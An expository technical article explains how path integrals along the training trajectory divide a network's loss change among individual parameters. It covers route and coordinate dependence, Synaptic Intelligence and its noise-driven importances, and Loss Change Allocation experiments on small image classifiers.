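# Crediting individual weights for what a neural network learns: path integrals along the training trajectory

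## How a change in loss is divided among parameters

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. These numbers are its parameters, or weights, and they include the constants added at each unit, called biases. The four small image classifiers that Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) examined in *LCA* had between 84,060 and 1,371,658 parameters each, and large language models have billions.

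Training starts from random parameter values and changes them in small steps to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on a stated set of examples. At any setting of the parameters, the gradient gives one slope for each parameter, which is how fast the loss would rise if that parameter alone increased. Gradient descent, the simplest training procedure, repeatedly moves every parameter a little way against its slope. Practical optimisers estimate the slopes from a small batch of examples and carry over part of their earlier steps, so individual parameters often move in the direction that raises the loss. The sequence of settings that the parameters pass through over thousands of steps is called the training trajectory. It can be pictured as a route through a space with one axis per parameter, over a landscape whose height is the loss. Researchers often save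 copies of the parameters along the route, called checkpoints.

An engineer normally watches only the loss at each training step. The gradients and parameter updates together make it possible to divide the fall in loss exactly among the parameters whose changes produced it.

### The identity and its split

Over a very short step, the change in loss is close to a sum with one term per parameter, each term being that parameter's slope multiplied by the distance it moved. Adding up these changes along the whole route, in the limit of infinitely short steps, gives a path integral:

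L(end) − L(start) = ∫ ∇L · dθ

Here L is the loss, θ the full list of parameters and ∇L the gradient. The dot stands for a sum over parameters, so the integral breaks into one integral for each of them:

L(end) − L(start) = C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ, where Cᵢ = ∫ (∂L/∂θᵢ) dθᵢ

The number Cᵢ is the credit of parameter i. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, used this split to find the weights a network should protect when it learns a new task. Lan and colleagues used it to study how training proceeds. Subtracting the starting loss from the final loss gives the total change with far less computation, but as *Localizing Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2019) points out, only the integral gives each parameter's contribution.

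Negative credit means that a parameter's motion lowered the loss, and positive credit means that it raised the loss. Lan and colleagues call these "helped" and "hurt". (Zenke and colleagues reverse the sign, so their helpful weights have positive scores.) If a parameter has a slope of −0.2 and increases by 0.01, its credit for that step is −0.002, in the same units as the loss. A parameter gets zero credit if it doesn't move or if its slope is zero. A researcher can sum credits over a layer, a stretch of training, or both, and the sums will still add up to the whole change in loss.

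The division is exact only for the integral itself. Real optimisers take finite steps, so any calculation has to approximate the slopes along each step, which introduces some numerical error. Estimating those slopes from the same batches used for training also biases the result.

The change in loss can also be divided among things other than parameters. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) splits one finite optimiser step into components and divides the change in loss among them by integrating the gradient along the short segment between the old and new parameter settings.

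### The division depends on the route

The total change in loss depends only on the starting and final weights, but its division among parameters also depends on the path between them. A network with two weights, x and y, can illustrate this. It multiplies its input by x and then by y, so an input of 1 gives an output of xy. If the correct output is 1, the shortfall 1 − xy can serve as the loss. When training moves the weights from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the loss falls from 1 to 0, a change of −1.

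The slope for x is −y, and the slope for y is −x. If x moves from 0 to 1 first, y is still 0, so the slope for x is 0 and x gets no credit. When y then moves, x is already 1, so the slope for y is −1 throughout and y is credited with the entire change of −1. If y moves first, x is credited with the entire change instead. Along the straight line, the two weights are always equal, so each slope changes evenly from 0 to −1 and each weight is credited with −1/2.

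| Route from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Credit to x | Credit to y |
|---|---|---|
| x first, then y | 0 | −1 |
| y first, then x | −1 | 0 |
| Straight line | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Along the curve y = x² | −1/3 | −2/3 |
| y down to −1, x across to 1, y up to 1 | +1 | −2 |

On the last of these routes, x "hurts" because it moves while y is negative, which raises the loss from 1 to 2. Its net change is still the same as in every other row, and the final network is identical.

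The credit x receives differs between two routes by the integral of the mixed second derivative, ∂²L/∂x∂y, over the area between them. At a given value of x, the routes pass at two different heights, y, and the slope for x differs between those heights by the mixed derivative accumulated from one to the other. Summing these differences over all values of x gives the integral over the area. Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020) derive the result from Stokes' theorem in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*. In the example, the mixed derivative is −1 everywhere and the two L-shaped routes enclose a square of area 1, so x's credit differs by 1 between them, and y's credit differs by 1 in the opposite direction.

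The mixed derivative measures how much the effect of one parameter depends on the value of another. If it is zero for every pair, the loss is a sum of separate functions of single parameters, and every route gives the same division. In a neural network, a signal passes through successive layers whose weights multiply, as x and y do, so different routes usually give different divisions. The difference grows with the strength of the interactions and the area between the routes.

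Economists met the same problem when dividing the cost of a joint project among its participants, and machine-learning researchers met it again when dividing a network's output among its inputs. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) explained that each route from a baseline input to the actual input defines its own attribution method. They argued for the straight line partly because it treats interchangeable inputs alike, and presented a proof that no other single route does so. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives a counterexample, a curved route on which inputs with equal distances to travel change at the same rate while the rest change at different rates. Another method, the Shapley value from game theory, averages over every order in which the inputs could change one at a time. Ward and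 colleagues prove that this average agrees with the straight line when the function contains nothing more complicated than products of two inputs. The loss 1 − xy is such a function, and the average of its first two rows is the third.

Training has an advantage over these problems because the parameters actually followed a path, so credit computed along it is a fact about that training run. A second run that reached the same network by another path could produce a different ranking of the weights. When the trajectory is missing, researchers have to choose a path, and the credit then describes that path rather than one an optimiser took. *Restoring without Forgetting* (2026), for example, joins two image-restoration networks with a straight line.

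### Changing the coordinates

The axes along which we divide credit are also a choice, because a point in parameter space can be described by many sets of coordinates. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) works through the rules for changing coordinates. If new coordinates double the length of a step, they halve the slope, so the product of the two stays the same. The same cancellation holds for any smooth, reversible change of coordinates, including those that mix parameters.

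Changing coordinates therefore doesn't change the total credit of a block of parameters, such as a layer, as long as the new coordinates mix the block's parameters only with each other and the training path is the same. Rescaling a single parameter doesn't change its credit, but mixing it with other parameters does, because the new axis no longer corresponds to the old parameter.

The division of credit can depend heavily on the choice of axes, as the loss 1 − xy shows. Rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (y − x)/√2. The loss becomes 1 − u²/2 + v²/2, which has no mixed term. Now u is credited with −1 and v with 0 on every route in the table, including the one on which x was credited with raising the loss. The credit varied between routes only because it was divided along the x and y axes. No single rotation does the same for a real network as a whole, because the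 Hessian (the matrix of all second derivatives) changes from place to place, and a rotation that removes the mixed terms at one point generally brings them back at another. Choosing the axes carefully can still help. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) divides credit among directions in which the loss curves strongly, instead of among single weights.

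The credit given to a whole block of weights, such as a layer, still depends on the route taken in training, because its weights interact with those of other layers. Kristiadi and colleagues note that gradient descent is usually run without the correction that would keep its trajectory the same when the coordinates change. Retraining in new coordinates can therefore change the route, and so change the credits even for whole layers.

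### Credit and need

A weight's credit measures how much its movement lowered the loss during training, not whether the finished network needs that weight. Finding out whether the network needs it involves only the end of the training trajectory, where someone can change the weight and see what happens to the network's outputs.

In the two-weight network, setting either x or y to zero after training raises the loss from 0 back to 1. Both weights are equally necessary, yet x gets no credit on the first route in the table. A weight can also get credit without being necessary. Suppose the loss is (1 − a)(1 − b), so that either weight alone can solve the task, and a moves from 0 to 1 before b does. Then a gets all the credit, but once b has also reached 1, setting a back to zero doesn't raise the loss.

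Credit and importance differ most for weights that never move. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, studied transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Attention layers in a transformer carry information between positions in a text, and feed-forward layers (MLPs) process each position separately. Zhong and Andreas froze all of these inner layers at their random starting values and trained only the embeddings, the tables that turn symbols into lists of numbers at the input and back into symbols at the output. The task was to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 199. A network of width 1,024 trained this way reached 100% accuracy on sums it had not seen in training. Its inner layers receive exactly zero credit, but the network needs them because the embeddings treat each symbol separately and only attention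 can combine the two numbers.

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, froze a smaller part: the query and key weights, which control the earlier positions that attention draws on. On a task of looking up a value in a list of up to 30 pairs, networks with these weights frozen at random still scored 97%. Accuracy fell to 11% when they replaced the whole mechanism with a fixed random mixing that ignored the input. On modular addition, both versions scored 100%. The frozen weights get zero credit on both tasks, so their credit doesn't show whether a task needs them.

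The accounting alone does not connect credit with function, so researchers have used three kinds of test to check the connection. One is to see whether the credits recover a structure known in advance. Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a small model to add three-digit numbers, a task in which some digits require carrying a 1, and checked whether they could use the credits to identify those digits without labels. This test works only when the structure is already known, and a pattern in the credits may accompany a skill without locating the weights that carry it out.

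A more direct method is ablation, which means removing the chosen weights, usually by setting them to zero, and seeing what the network can no longer do. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) did this with a related path integral that divides a network's predictions among parameters, training examples and steps. It kept only the highest-scoring weights of an image classifier, left the output layer whole, and found accuracy competitive with an established pruning method that retrains as it goes. The paper also states that its framework is not designed to give causal explanations. Ablating one weight at a time can miss what a weight contributes. In the network with the loss (1 − a)(1 − b), removing a or b alone does no damage, but removing both ruins the network. Zero is also an arbitrary choice of value, and setting weights to it may break a network for reasons unrelated to the skill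 in question.

Another way to locate what a network has learned is to transplant trained weights and test whether the skill comes with them. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained one-layer transformers to memorise random 100-bit strings, then trained them on a new set for the same number of steps. By the end, the networks had forgotten the first set. The researchers then restored the MLP weights saved just before the switch, kept the new attention weights, and did no further training. Recall of the first set rose above chance. This is good evidence that the MLP weights held information specific to those strings, but it doesn't show which weights within the MLP mattered.

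## Synaptic Intelligence: using credit to protect old skills

A network that learns a new task usually gets worse at the tasks it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (Zenke and Laborieux, 2024) illustrates this with a network that learns to tell handwritten zeros from ones and then trains only on twos and threes. By the end, its accuracy on zeros and ones has dropped close to chance. The same network can learn all ten digits when their images are mixed together, so it has enough capacity. It forgets because each task has its own loss over the same parameters. Gradient descent on the new loss changes any weight that helps lower it, including weights the old task needs, and the rise in the old loss has no effect on training.

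Storing old examples and mixing them into later training is an effective remedy, but the data may be private or too large to keep. Synaptic Intelligence, which Zenke, Poole and Ganguli introduced in 2017, needs no old examples. The more credit a weight has for an old task, the more firmly the method holds it in place during the next one.

### From credit to a penalty

While the network trains on a task, the program keeps a running total for each weight k:

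ωₖ = −Σ gₖ Δθₖ

Here gₖ is the slope of the loss with respect to the weight at one training step, and Δθₖ is the distance the weight moves in that step. The minus sign gives a positive score to weights whose changes lowered the loss. The total takes almost no extra computation, since training already produces both numbers.

When the task ends, the program turns the score into an importance:

Ωₖ = ωₖ / (Δₖ² + ξ)

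Δₖ is the weight's net change over the task. The small constant ξ, called the damping term, keeps the ratio from becoming extremely large when a weight ends near where it began.

On the next task, the network minimises the new loss plus a penalty:

L_new + c Σ Ωₖ (θₖ − θ̃ₖ)²

The reference value θ̃ₖ is the weight's value at the end of the previous task, and c sets the strength of the protection. The penalty pulls each weight toward its reference value like a spring with stiffness proportional to the weight's importance. After each further task, the program adds the new importances to the old ones, resets the running totals to zero and sets the reference values to the current weights.

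Dividing by squared displacement makes the penalty a stand-in for the old loss. Suppose a weight moved by 0.5 during the old task and was credited with a score of 0.3. With no damping, its importance is 0.3/0.25 = 1.2. If the weight moves all the way back, the penalty (with c = 1) rises by 1.2 × 0.25 = 0.3, which equals the improvement credited to the weight. A weight with the same score that moved only 0.1 gets an importance of 30, because a much smaller movement would undo the same gain. Zenke and colleagues derive this match for two tasks and rely on experiments for longer sequences. In principle c should be 1, but they usually had to choose a smaller value because noisy gradients inflate the scores.

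The penalty has the same form as in elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues had published shortly before. EWC computes each weight's importance at the end of a task, from how sensitive the network's predictions are to that weight, while Synaptic Intelligence accumulates it along the whole training trajectory.

### What the integral gives on a quadratic loss

A parabola shows why credit might measure sensitivity. If the loss is ½hθ², where h is the curvature, a weight that starts at distance d from the minimum gets a credit of ½hd² for moving there. Dividing by d² leaves h/2, so the penalty is (h/2)θ², which is the same as the old loss.

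For many weights, the corresponding loss is ½(θ − θ*)ᵀH(θ − θ*), where θ* is the minimum and H is the Hessian. Under gradient descent with very small steps, each weight moves at a speed proportional to its slope, so its score is the integral of its squared slope over time. The calculation is easiest along the eigenvectors of H, the directions in which the curvatures act independently. Along an eigenvector with curvature λ_α, the remaining distance to the minimum shrinks exponentially from its starting value d_α, at a rate proportional to λ_α. Squaring the slope of weight k and integrating until training has converged gives

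ωₖ = Σ_α Σ_β u_kα u_kβ d_α d_β · λ_α λ_β / (λ_α + λ_β)

where u_kα is the component of eigenvector α along weight k.

If the Hessian is diagonal, the weights don't interact and each eigenvector lies along a single weight. The double sum then has one term per weight, with λ²/(2λ) = λ/2, so ωₖ = ½ Hₖₖ dₖ². Dividing ωₖ by the squared displacement gives half the weight's curvature. Zenke and colleagues leave out this ½ in the diagonal case, although their general formula implies it. The omission has no practical effect because c rescales all the importances together. With the ½ included, the penalty at c = 1 reproduces the old loss exactly.

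When the weights interact, the score for a single run mixes the curvatures of several directions. If the starting points are random, with independent displacements of variance σ² along the Hessian's eigenvectors, the average score is ½σ²Hₖₖ, which is again proportional to the diagonal of the Hessian.

The paper also covers a loss that curves in only one direction, and concludes that the normalised importances equal the diagonal entries of the Hessian. This doesn't follow from the method's normalisation, which divides each weight's score by its squared displacement. For example, the loss ½(2x + y)² has a Hessian with diagonal entries 4 and 1. Gradient descent from (2, 1) runs straight to (0, 0) and lowers the loss by 12.5, of which the method credits 10 to x and 2.5 to y. The squared displacements are 4 and 1, so both weights get an importance of 2.5, even though moving x alone raises the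 loss four times as much as moving y alone by the same distance. A large damping term brings the ratio of the importances closer to 4 to 1, because it makes the two divisors nearly equal.

In a real network the Hessian changes during training, so a weight's score has no exact relation to the curvature at the end. Zenke and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that in practice their importances correlate with measures taken at the endpoint.

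### The benchmarks of 2017

The experiments used small networks and image datasets that were standard at the time. In Split MNIST, a network with two hidden layers of 256 units learned the ten handwritten digits in five pairs. By the end, accuracy on the first two pairs had fallen to chance without the penalty, but had dropped only slightly with it. Each pair had its own output units, so the network didn't need to identify which pair an image came from.

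In Permuted MNIST, every task uses all ten digits but shuffles the pixels in a different fixed order. A larger network learned ten such tasks in sequence, and its final accuracy was about the same as EWC's and only slightly below that of a network trained on all ten tasks at once. Zenke and colleagues also compared the weights' scores between tasks and found that, without the penalty, tasks increasingly used the same weights in the second hidden layer. The scores there were largely uncorrelated when the penalty was applied, as they would be if new tasks used different weights.

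In the hardest test, networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and then on five groups of ten classes from the related CIFAR-100. The protected network did better than the unprotected one on every task except the last. These results made the method a common baseline, but they don't show why it worked.

### The noise in the score

The derivation assumes that the slope in the running total is the slope of the loss over the whole training set. In practice, the slope is computed on a mini-batch, which also determines the update. *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (Benzing, 2020) works out how this affects the score.

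Suppose the mini-batch gradient for one weight is g + σ, where g is the slope on the full training set and σ is random noise with mean zero. Under plain gradient descent with a step size of 1, the weight moves by −(g + σ). The score for the step should be g(g + σ), which averages g². The program instead records (g + σ)², which averages g² plus the variance of the noise. If g is 0.01 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the correct average is 0.0001 and the recorded one is 0.0101, about a hundred times larger. Even a weight whose true slope is zero gets a positive score at every step.

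Zenke and colleagues knew that noise would inflate the scores. A smaller c would correct for this if noise inflated every weight's score by the same factor, but some weights have much noisier gradients than others, so the noise also changes which weights rank as important.

The experiments used Adam, an optimiser that keeps two running averages for each weight. One of them, m, averages recent gradients, with the newest counting for a tenth. The other, v, averages recent squared gradients over a longer period. Each step moves the weight by −ηm/√v, where η is the learning rate. The score for one step is therefore

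η [0.1 (g + σ)² + 0.9 (g + σ) m_old] / √v

where m_old is the average before the current batch. The noise in the current batch is independent of m_old, so it averages out of the right-hand term. In the left-hand term it is squared and stays. If the noise is large enough, the left-hand term dominates, and the total score is roughly a sum of squared mini-batch gradients, each divided by √v.

Since v is an average of squared mini-batch gradients, Benzing reasoned that this sum should be proportional to v/√v, or √v. This assumes that gradients shrink during training, so that the sum gives more weight to later steps, as v does. Benzing checked the result by correlating the method's importances with √v. The correlation was almost 1 on Permuted MNIST, about 0.9 on the first CIFAR task, and lower on later CIFAR tasks, where a strong penalty also moved the weights.

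Adam's v often stands in for the Fisher information, which EWC uses. For a single weight, the Fisher information is the average squared slope of the log-probability of a label, with labels drawn from the network's own predictions. It measures how strongly the predictions respond to a small change in that weight, and it approximates the Hessian when the predictions match the true labels well. Adam's v uses the labels in the data and squares the gradient after averaging over a batch, but when noise dominates, it is still roughly proportional to the Fisher information. Although the formula for Synaptic Intelligence came from a different idea, under Adam it gives weights an importance close to the square root of what EWC gives them.

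Benzing then tested whether the protection came from the credit or the noise. An unbiased version of the score took the slope from a second, independent mini-batch, so its noise was unrelated to the update. A noise-only version multiplied the update by the difference between the two mini-batch gradients. The true slope cancels in that difference, so this score contains no estimate of credit. The table gives the average test accuracy over all tasks after training on the last one, with the penalty strength tuned separately for each method.

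| Importance measure | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR |
|---|---|---|
| Original Synaptic Intelligence | 97.2% | 74.4% |
| Noise only | 97.2% | 75.1% |
| Unbiased credit | 96.3% | 72.5% |
| √v from Adam | 97.3% | 74.1% |
| Fisher information (EWC) | 97.1% | 73.1% |

Removing the noise made the method worse on both benchmarks, while keeping only the noise did not. The standard errors were 0.1 to 0.3 points, so the gaps between the noise-only and unbiased versions are much too large to be random variation. When Benzing summed the scores over all weights, noise contributed five to six times as much as credit.

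If Synaptic Intelligence depends on noise, as the analysis suggests, larger batches should hurt it because they contain less noise. When Benzing raised the batch size from 256 to 2,048, the method's accuracy fell to 96.2% on Permuted MNIST and 70.0% on Split CIFAR. A version of √v corrected for large batches held up, at 97.1% and 74.4%.

The measure that worked in Synaptic Intelligence was closer to how sensitive the trained network is to each weight, which is more directly related than true credit to whether a skill depends on that weight. The method's success is therefore not evidence that true credit identifies the weights a skill depends on.

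The unbiased credit was still informative, since its 96.3% beat two simpler measures of importance that Benzing tried. Giving every weight the same importance reached only 88% on Permuted MNIST, and basing importance on the size of each weight stayed below 95%. The benchmarks didn't include a version that computed each slope on the full training set, so noise in the extra mini-batch could account for part of the remaining shortfall. Lan and colleagues' Loss Change Allocation does use that full gradient, but it takes much more computation, and Benzing suggested the two-batch estimate as a substitute that needs less.

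On Permuted MNIST, ξ was 0.1 and nearly all the squared displacements were tiny by comparison, so the division meant to turn credit into curvature had almost no effect. On the first CIFAR task, even the unbiased scores, which estimate true credit, correlated strongly with √v, a measure of sensitivity, before any division. This correlation came mostly from a few weights with very large scores. Without the top 5%, it fell to 0.5 for the unbiased scores but stayed at 0.9 for the original ones.

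The importances also depend on the optimiser. Under plain gradient descent, the score is a sum of squared mini-batch gradients, each multiplied by the learning rate at that step, so a schedule that lowers the learning rate makes early training count for more. If an optimiser divided each gradient by its average square, every weight would have about the same importance.

### Noisier data and longer sequences

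*Affect and Effect* (Peire, Li and Schuller, 2026) applied synaptic intelligence to electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. The network classified people's emotions as they watched film clips, and each new person counted as a new task. EEG signals are noisy, and this noise enters the score in the same way as noise from batch sampling. When the researchers made the batches smaller, gradient variance and the size of the path integral rose together, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.91 on the two datasets. They attribute much of that rise to batch sampling, so the experiment shows that the score is sensitive to noise in general but doesn't isolate the effect of EEG noise.

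The penalty reduced forgetting. On the DREAMER dataset, accuracy on earlier people fell by an average of 31 percentage points from its level just after training, compared with 52 without protection. But part of this gain arose because the network learned each new person less well, so it had less accuracy to lose. Mean accuracy over the sequence rose only from 38.8% to 40.7%, and neither dataset showed a significant improvement on people the network had never seen. The weights also became harder to change as the sequence went on, because the method adds importances from task to task and never removes any. *Gradient-Free Continual Learning in Spiking Neural Networks via Inter-Spike Interval Regularization* (Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in networks whose units communicate by brief pulses, importance measures based on gradients did worse than no protection on one digit benchmark.

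Synaptic Intelligence did better as part of a larger system. In *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models on 100 sets of questions and answers in sequence, then tested them on all 100. After ordinary training, the models answered an average of 1.2% of the questions correctly. The researchers tried every combination of four remedies for forgetting, including Synaptic Intelligence and replay, in which the model practises on text generated by an earlier version of itself. Averaged over all combinations of the other three, adding Synaptic Intelligence raised final recall by 0.3 percentage points on random symbol pairs, 5.8 on invented facts and 6.3 on real questions. Replay added between 9.5 and 19.3 points. With all four remedies, average recall reached 34.9%.

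One of the other remedies conflicted with protecting individual weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a model's large weight matrices fixed and, for each one, trains two small matrices whose product is added to it. The merged variant folds this product into the large matrix after every task and starts again with new small matrices. The stored importances and reference values belong to the old small matrices, so the penalty constrains new parameters that do different jobs. On the symbol pairs, Synaptic Intelligence and merged LoRA worked significantly less well together than expected from their separate effects. The other two datasets showed no such loss.

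The method also needs clear boundaries between tasks, which are often missing outside a benchmark. *Free-Energy-Gated Plasticity for Real-Time Online Motor Learning in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) includes a variant for robots that learn continuously. This variant updates the importances after every step and divides by the sum of squared steps instead of the squared net displacement. The reference values stay fixed at the robot's initial weights.

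### Locating what was forgotten

The same integral can trace forgetting to individual weights if the slopes come from the old task's loss while the network trains on the new task. Training on the new task determines the path the weights take, and a weight with positive credit (a rise in the old loss) contributed to forgetting. Computing these slopes requires examples from the old task, so this is a way to study forgetting and can't replace a method that works without those examples.

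Wiewel and Yang, in *Localizing Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, did this for a small image classifier with two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, followed by three dense layers, in which every unit connects to every unit of the layer before. They summed the credits within each layer and repeated each experiment ten times, in three situations:

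- The network learned digits and then items of clothing, with separate output units for each.
- The network learned digits and then the same digits with their pixels shuffled, with shared output units.
- The network learned some digits and then others, again with shared output units.

In all three, the dense layers contributed more to forgetting than the convolutional layers, and biases contributed little. The weights of the second convolutional layer lowered the old loss on average, although this varied widely between runs when the network was learning new digits.

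Within the dense layers, the contribution for clothing and shuffled pixels fell from the first layer to the output, roughly in line with the number of units. For new digits, it rose towards the output, even though the output layer has the fewest units, and total forgetting was also greatest. This may be because, as Farquhar and Gal had earlier suggested, images of different digits look alike and so produce larger gradients in the last layer.

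This is useful evidence about where the old loss rose during training. It doesn't establish that the old skill was stored in the output layer, or that protecting this layer would have saved it. If the last layer had stayed fixed, the earlier layers would have changed differently. Wiewel and Yang didn't restore the old output weights to see how much accuracy returned, which would have been a direct test.

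### Dividing forgetting among parts of an update

Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson, in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, divide the change in an old loss between two parts of each Adam step δ. The history part, h, comes from the stored average of earlier gradients, and the current part, c, comes from the newest gradient. Apart from rounding, δ = h + c. The history part's share is an integral along the step:

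I_h = ∫₀¹ ∇L_old(θ + αδ) · h dα

Replacing h with c in the same integral gives the current part's share. The two shares add up to the change in the old loss, again apart from rounding. The gradient varies along the step while h and c stay fixed, so the shares include the effect of curvature.

The researchers trained three small language models to classify the sentiment of film reviews and then the topics of news articles, with one-word answers. They split the loss on the first task into confusion, where a model mistakes one old answer for another, and what they call leakage, where it shifts probability away from the old answers altogether. Leakage rose in all 18 training runs, while confusion fell in 16 of them. The models could mostly still choose between the old answers but became less likely to give any of them.

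For 13 of these runs, the researchers recomputed the gradients at every step and added up first-order estimates of the change in leakage, which use only the slope at the start of each step. In every run, history raised leakage and the current gradient lowered it. In one run of the Qwen3 model, history contributed +11.2 nats (the unit of a loss that uses natural logarithms) and the current gradient −2.7, while leakage rose by 10.5. The remaining 2.1 came mostly from the finite length of the steps. The harmful part of the history came from new-task gradients at least five steps old, while more recent ones usually protected the old answers.

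The full integral matters most when the slope changes a lot within a step. In a separate experiment with the OLMo model, the old loss should have fallen by 0.13 nats in one step, based on the slope at the start, but it rose by 0.29. The integral assigned +0.31 of this change to history and −0.02 to the current gradient. Such reversals seem to be rare. Of 19 large increases in a regular sample of steps from two of the models, the initial slope accounted for most of the rise in 17, and curvature added substantially to the other two.

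The researchers also erased the stored average at chosen moments, rescaled the next step to its original length, and trained for 32 steps. At first this sometimes helped and sometimes hurt performance on the old task, but by the end the average loss on the old task was lower in all six Adam runs tested. For the Pythia model, the average improvement was 0.127 nats. Erasing the stored average also changes how quickly a model learns the new task, so the researchers compared the Pythia models again at equal loss on that task. The improvement shrank to 0.026 nats at one level of new-task loss, and at another the loss on the old task was 0.004 nats worse. Most of the apparent protection therefore came from the models having made less progress on the new task.

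## Loss Change Allocation on small image classifiers

Loss Change Allocation (LCA) avoids the mini-batch noise that makes up most of the score in Synaptic Intelligence. Lan and colleagues computed every slope over the whole training set, while the optimiser still used mini-batches. They measured the loss on training images to keep learning separate from generalisation. *Localizing Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* had used the same division of the loss three months earlier to study forgetting.

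The experiments used four networks. Two were trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST: a fully connected network (FC) with layers of 100, 50 and 10 units, and LeNet, which has two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. Two were trained on CIFAR-10: ResNet-20, a 20-layer network with shortcuts that carry signals past some of the layers, and AllCNN, which uses convolutions throughout. The researchers trained each network with Adam in some runs and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) in others, usually adding momentum to SGD, which carries over part of the earlier steps. They left out common refinements such as data augmentation and a falling learning rate because they valued simple results over high accuracy.

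### Computing the credits

Multiplying a parameter's starting slope by the distance it moves gives a good estimate of its credit only if the slope hardly changes along the way. LCA replaces the starting slope with a weighted average of three slopes:

(1/6) [g(start) + 4 g(midpoint) + g(end)]

The coefficients 1, 4 and 1 come from Simpson's rule, a formula for approximating integrals that is exact when the slope along the step is a polynomial of degree three or less. The program then compares the sum of the credits with the actual change in loss. If the two differ by 0.001 or more, it halves the intervals by computing slopes at the quarter points, and keeps halving until the difference is below 0.001. Lan and colleagues also kept the accumulated error at the end of training below 1%.

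A parabola shows why the midpoint matters. Suppose the loss is ½θ² and a step takes θ from 1 to −0.8, past the minimum at 0. The loss falls from 0.5 to 0.32, a change of −0.18. The starting slope is 1 and the distance is −1.8, so the simple estimate is −1.8, ten times the actual change. The slopes at the midpoint and end are 0.1 and −0.8. The weighted average of the three slopes is (1 + 4 × 0.1 − 0.8)/6 = 0.1, and multiplying it by −1.8 gives the correct −0.18.

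Real training steps often overshoot in this way. For ResNet-20 with SGD, the simple estimate of the total drop in loss was almost 13 times the real drop, an error of about 1,190%. The weighted slopes reduced the error to 0.03%. The table gives the errors for SGD with momentum and the time the extra gradients took on one graphics processor (GPU).

| Network | Parameters | Training steps | Error, starting slope only | Error, weighted slopes | Gradient time per step |
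|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC | 84,060 | 880 | 171% | 0.001% | 0.4 s |
| LeNet | 808,970 | 880 | 275% | 0.02% | 2.4 s |
| ResNet-20 | 273,066 | 5,000 | 1,190% | 0.03% | 18–20 s |
| AllCNN | 1,371,658 | 5,000 | 1,372% | 0.14% | 36–42 s |

The simple estimate overestimated the fall in loss in every configuration. Its error was largest, at about 4,250%, on the FC network without momentum, which was trained at a high learning rate. These checks apply only to the sum over all parameters, so they could miss errors in individual credits that cancel out.

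Computing the full training-set gradients for one ResNet-20 run takes 18 to 20 seconds per step, or more than 25 hours in total on a single GPU. Lan and colleagues split the work across four GPUs. Each step also produces one credit per parameter, or about 1.2 megabytes for ResNet-20, which adds up to 6 gigabytes over the run.

The researchers could sum credits over neurons, layers or periods of training. They could also replace the overall loss with the loss on one class of images, such as zeros, to measure how much a parameter's movement helped the network recognise that class. Kangaslahti and colleagues later did the same for individual examples.

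### How many parameters help

Slightly more than half of the parameters lowered the loss in an average step. The share ranged from 50.2% for AllCNN with Adam to 57.8% for the FC network with SGD and momentum, and was between 50% and 51% in all the CIFAR-10 runs. These figures exclude parameters with zero credit. Such parameters made up about a fifth of the FC network, mostly because some pixels are black in every MNIST image, so the weights attached to them have no effect.

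The share of parameters that helped was only slightly higher in the early steps, when the loss was falling fastest. Training for too long therefore doesn't explain why the share was near half, although it should approach half once the loss stops falling. Nor did a reliably helpful group of parameters offset a harmful one. *Introducing LCA* (Zhou, Liu and Lan, 2019) reports that in ResNet-20, the parameters that helped most often did so in 53% of steps, and those that helped least often did so in 48%.

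Much of this back-and-forth comes from oscillation. Momentum carries a parameter down one side of a valley in the loss and up the other. The parameter helps on the way down and hurts on the way up, then turns around and does the same again. In ResNet-20 with SGD, the average weight reversed direction every 6.7 steps, and its slope changed sign every 9.5 steps. Zhou and colleagues observed that the weights and their slopes tended to fluctuate together, and concluded that the oscillation came from crossing valleys, not from mini-batch noise. Noise still seems to contribute. Across settings that trained well, the share of helpful parameters stayed between 50.3% and 51.6%, but in ResNet-20 it rose to 56.2% with batches of 5,000 images, a tenth of the training data. The network then did much worse on test images.

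Counting parameters ignores the size of their credits, which varied enormously. The distribution was heavy-tailed, meaning that very large credits, both helpful and harmful, were far more common than in a bell curve. Lan and colleagues estimate that the tails contributed about three times as much as a bell curve would predict. The average credit in one ResNet-20 run was −0.0000000024, a small remainder after much larger gains and losses had cancelled. A share close to half is therefore compatible with a large and steady fall in loss.

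The word "hurt" is also easy to misread. It describes the slope a parameter moved along while all the others were moving too, and doesn't mean that the network would have done better if the parameter had stayed still. For example, if the loss is ½(x + y)² and both weights start at 0.5, a step that moves x by −3 and y by +2 brings their sum from 1 to 0 and the loss from 0.5 to 0. The slope for both weights falls evenly from 1 to 0 and averages 0.5, so x gets a credit of −1.5 and y gets +1. By this measure y hurt, but if only x had moved, the sum would have overshot to −2 and the loss would have risen to 2.

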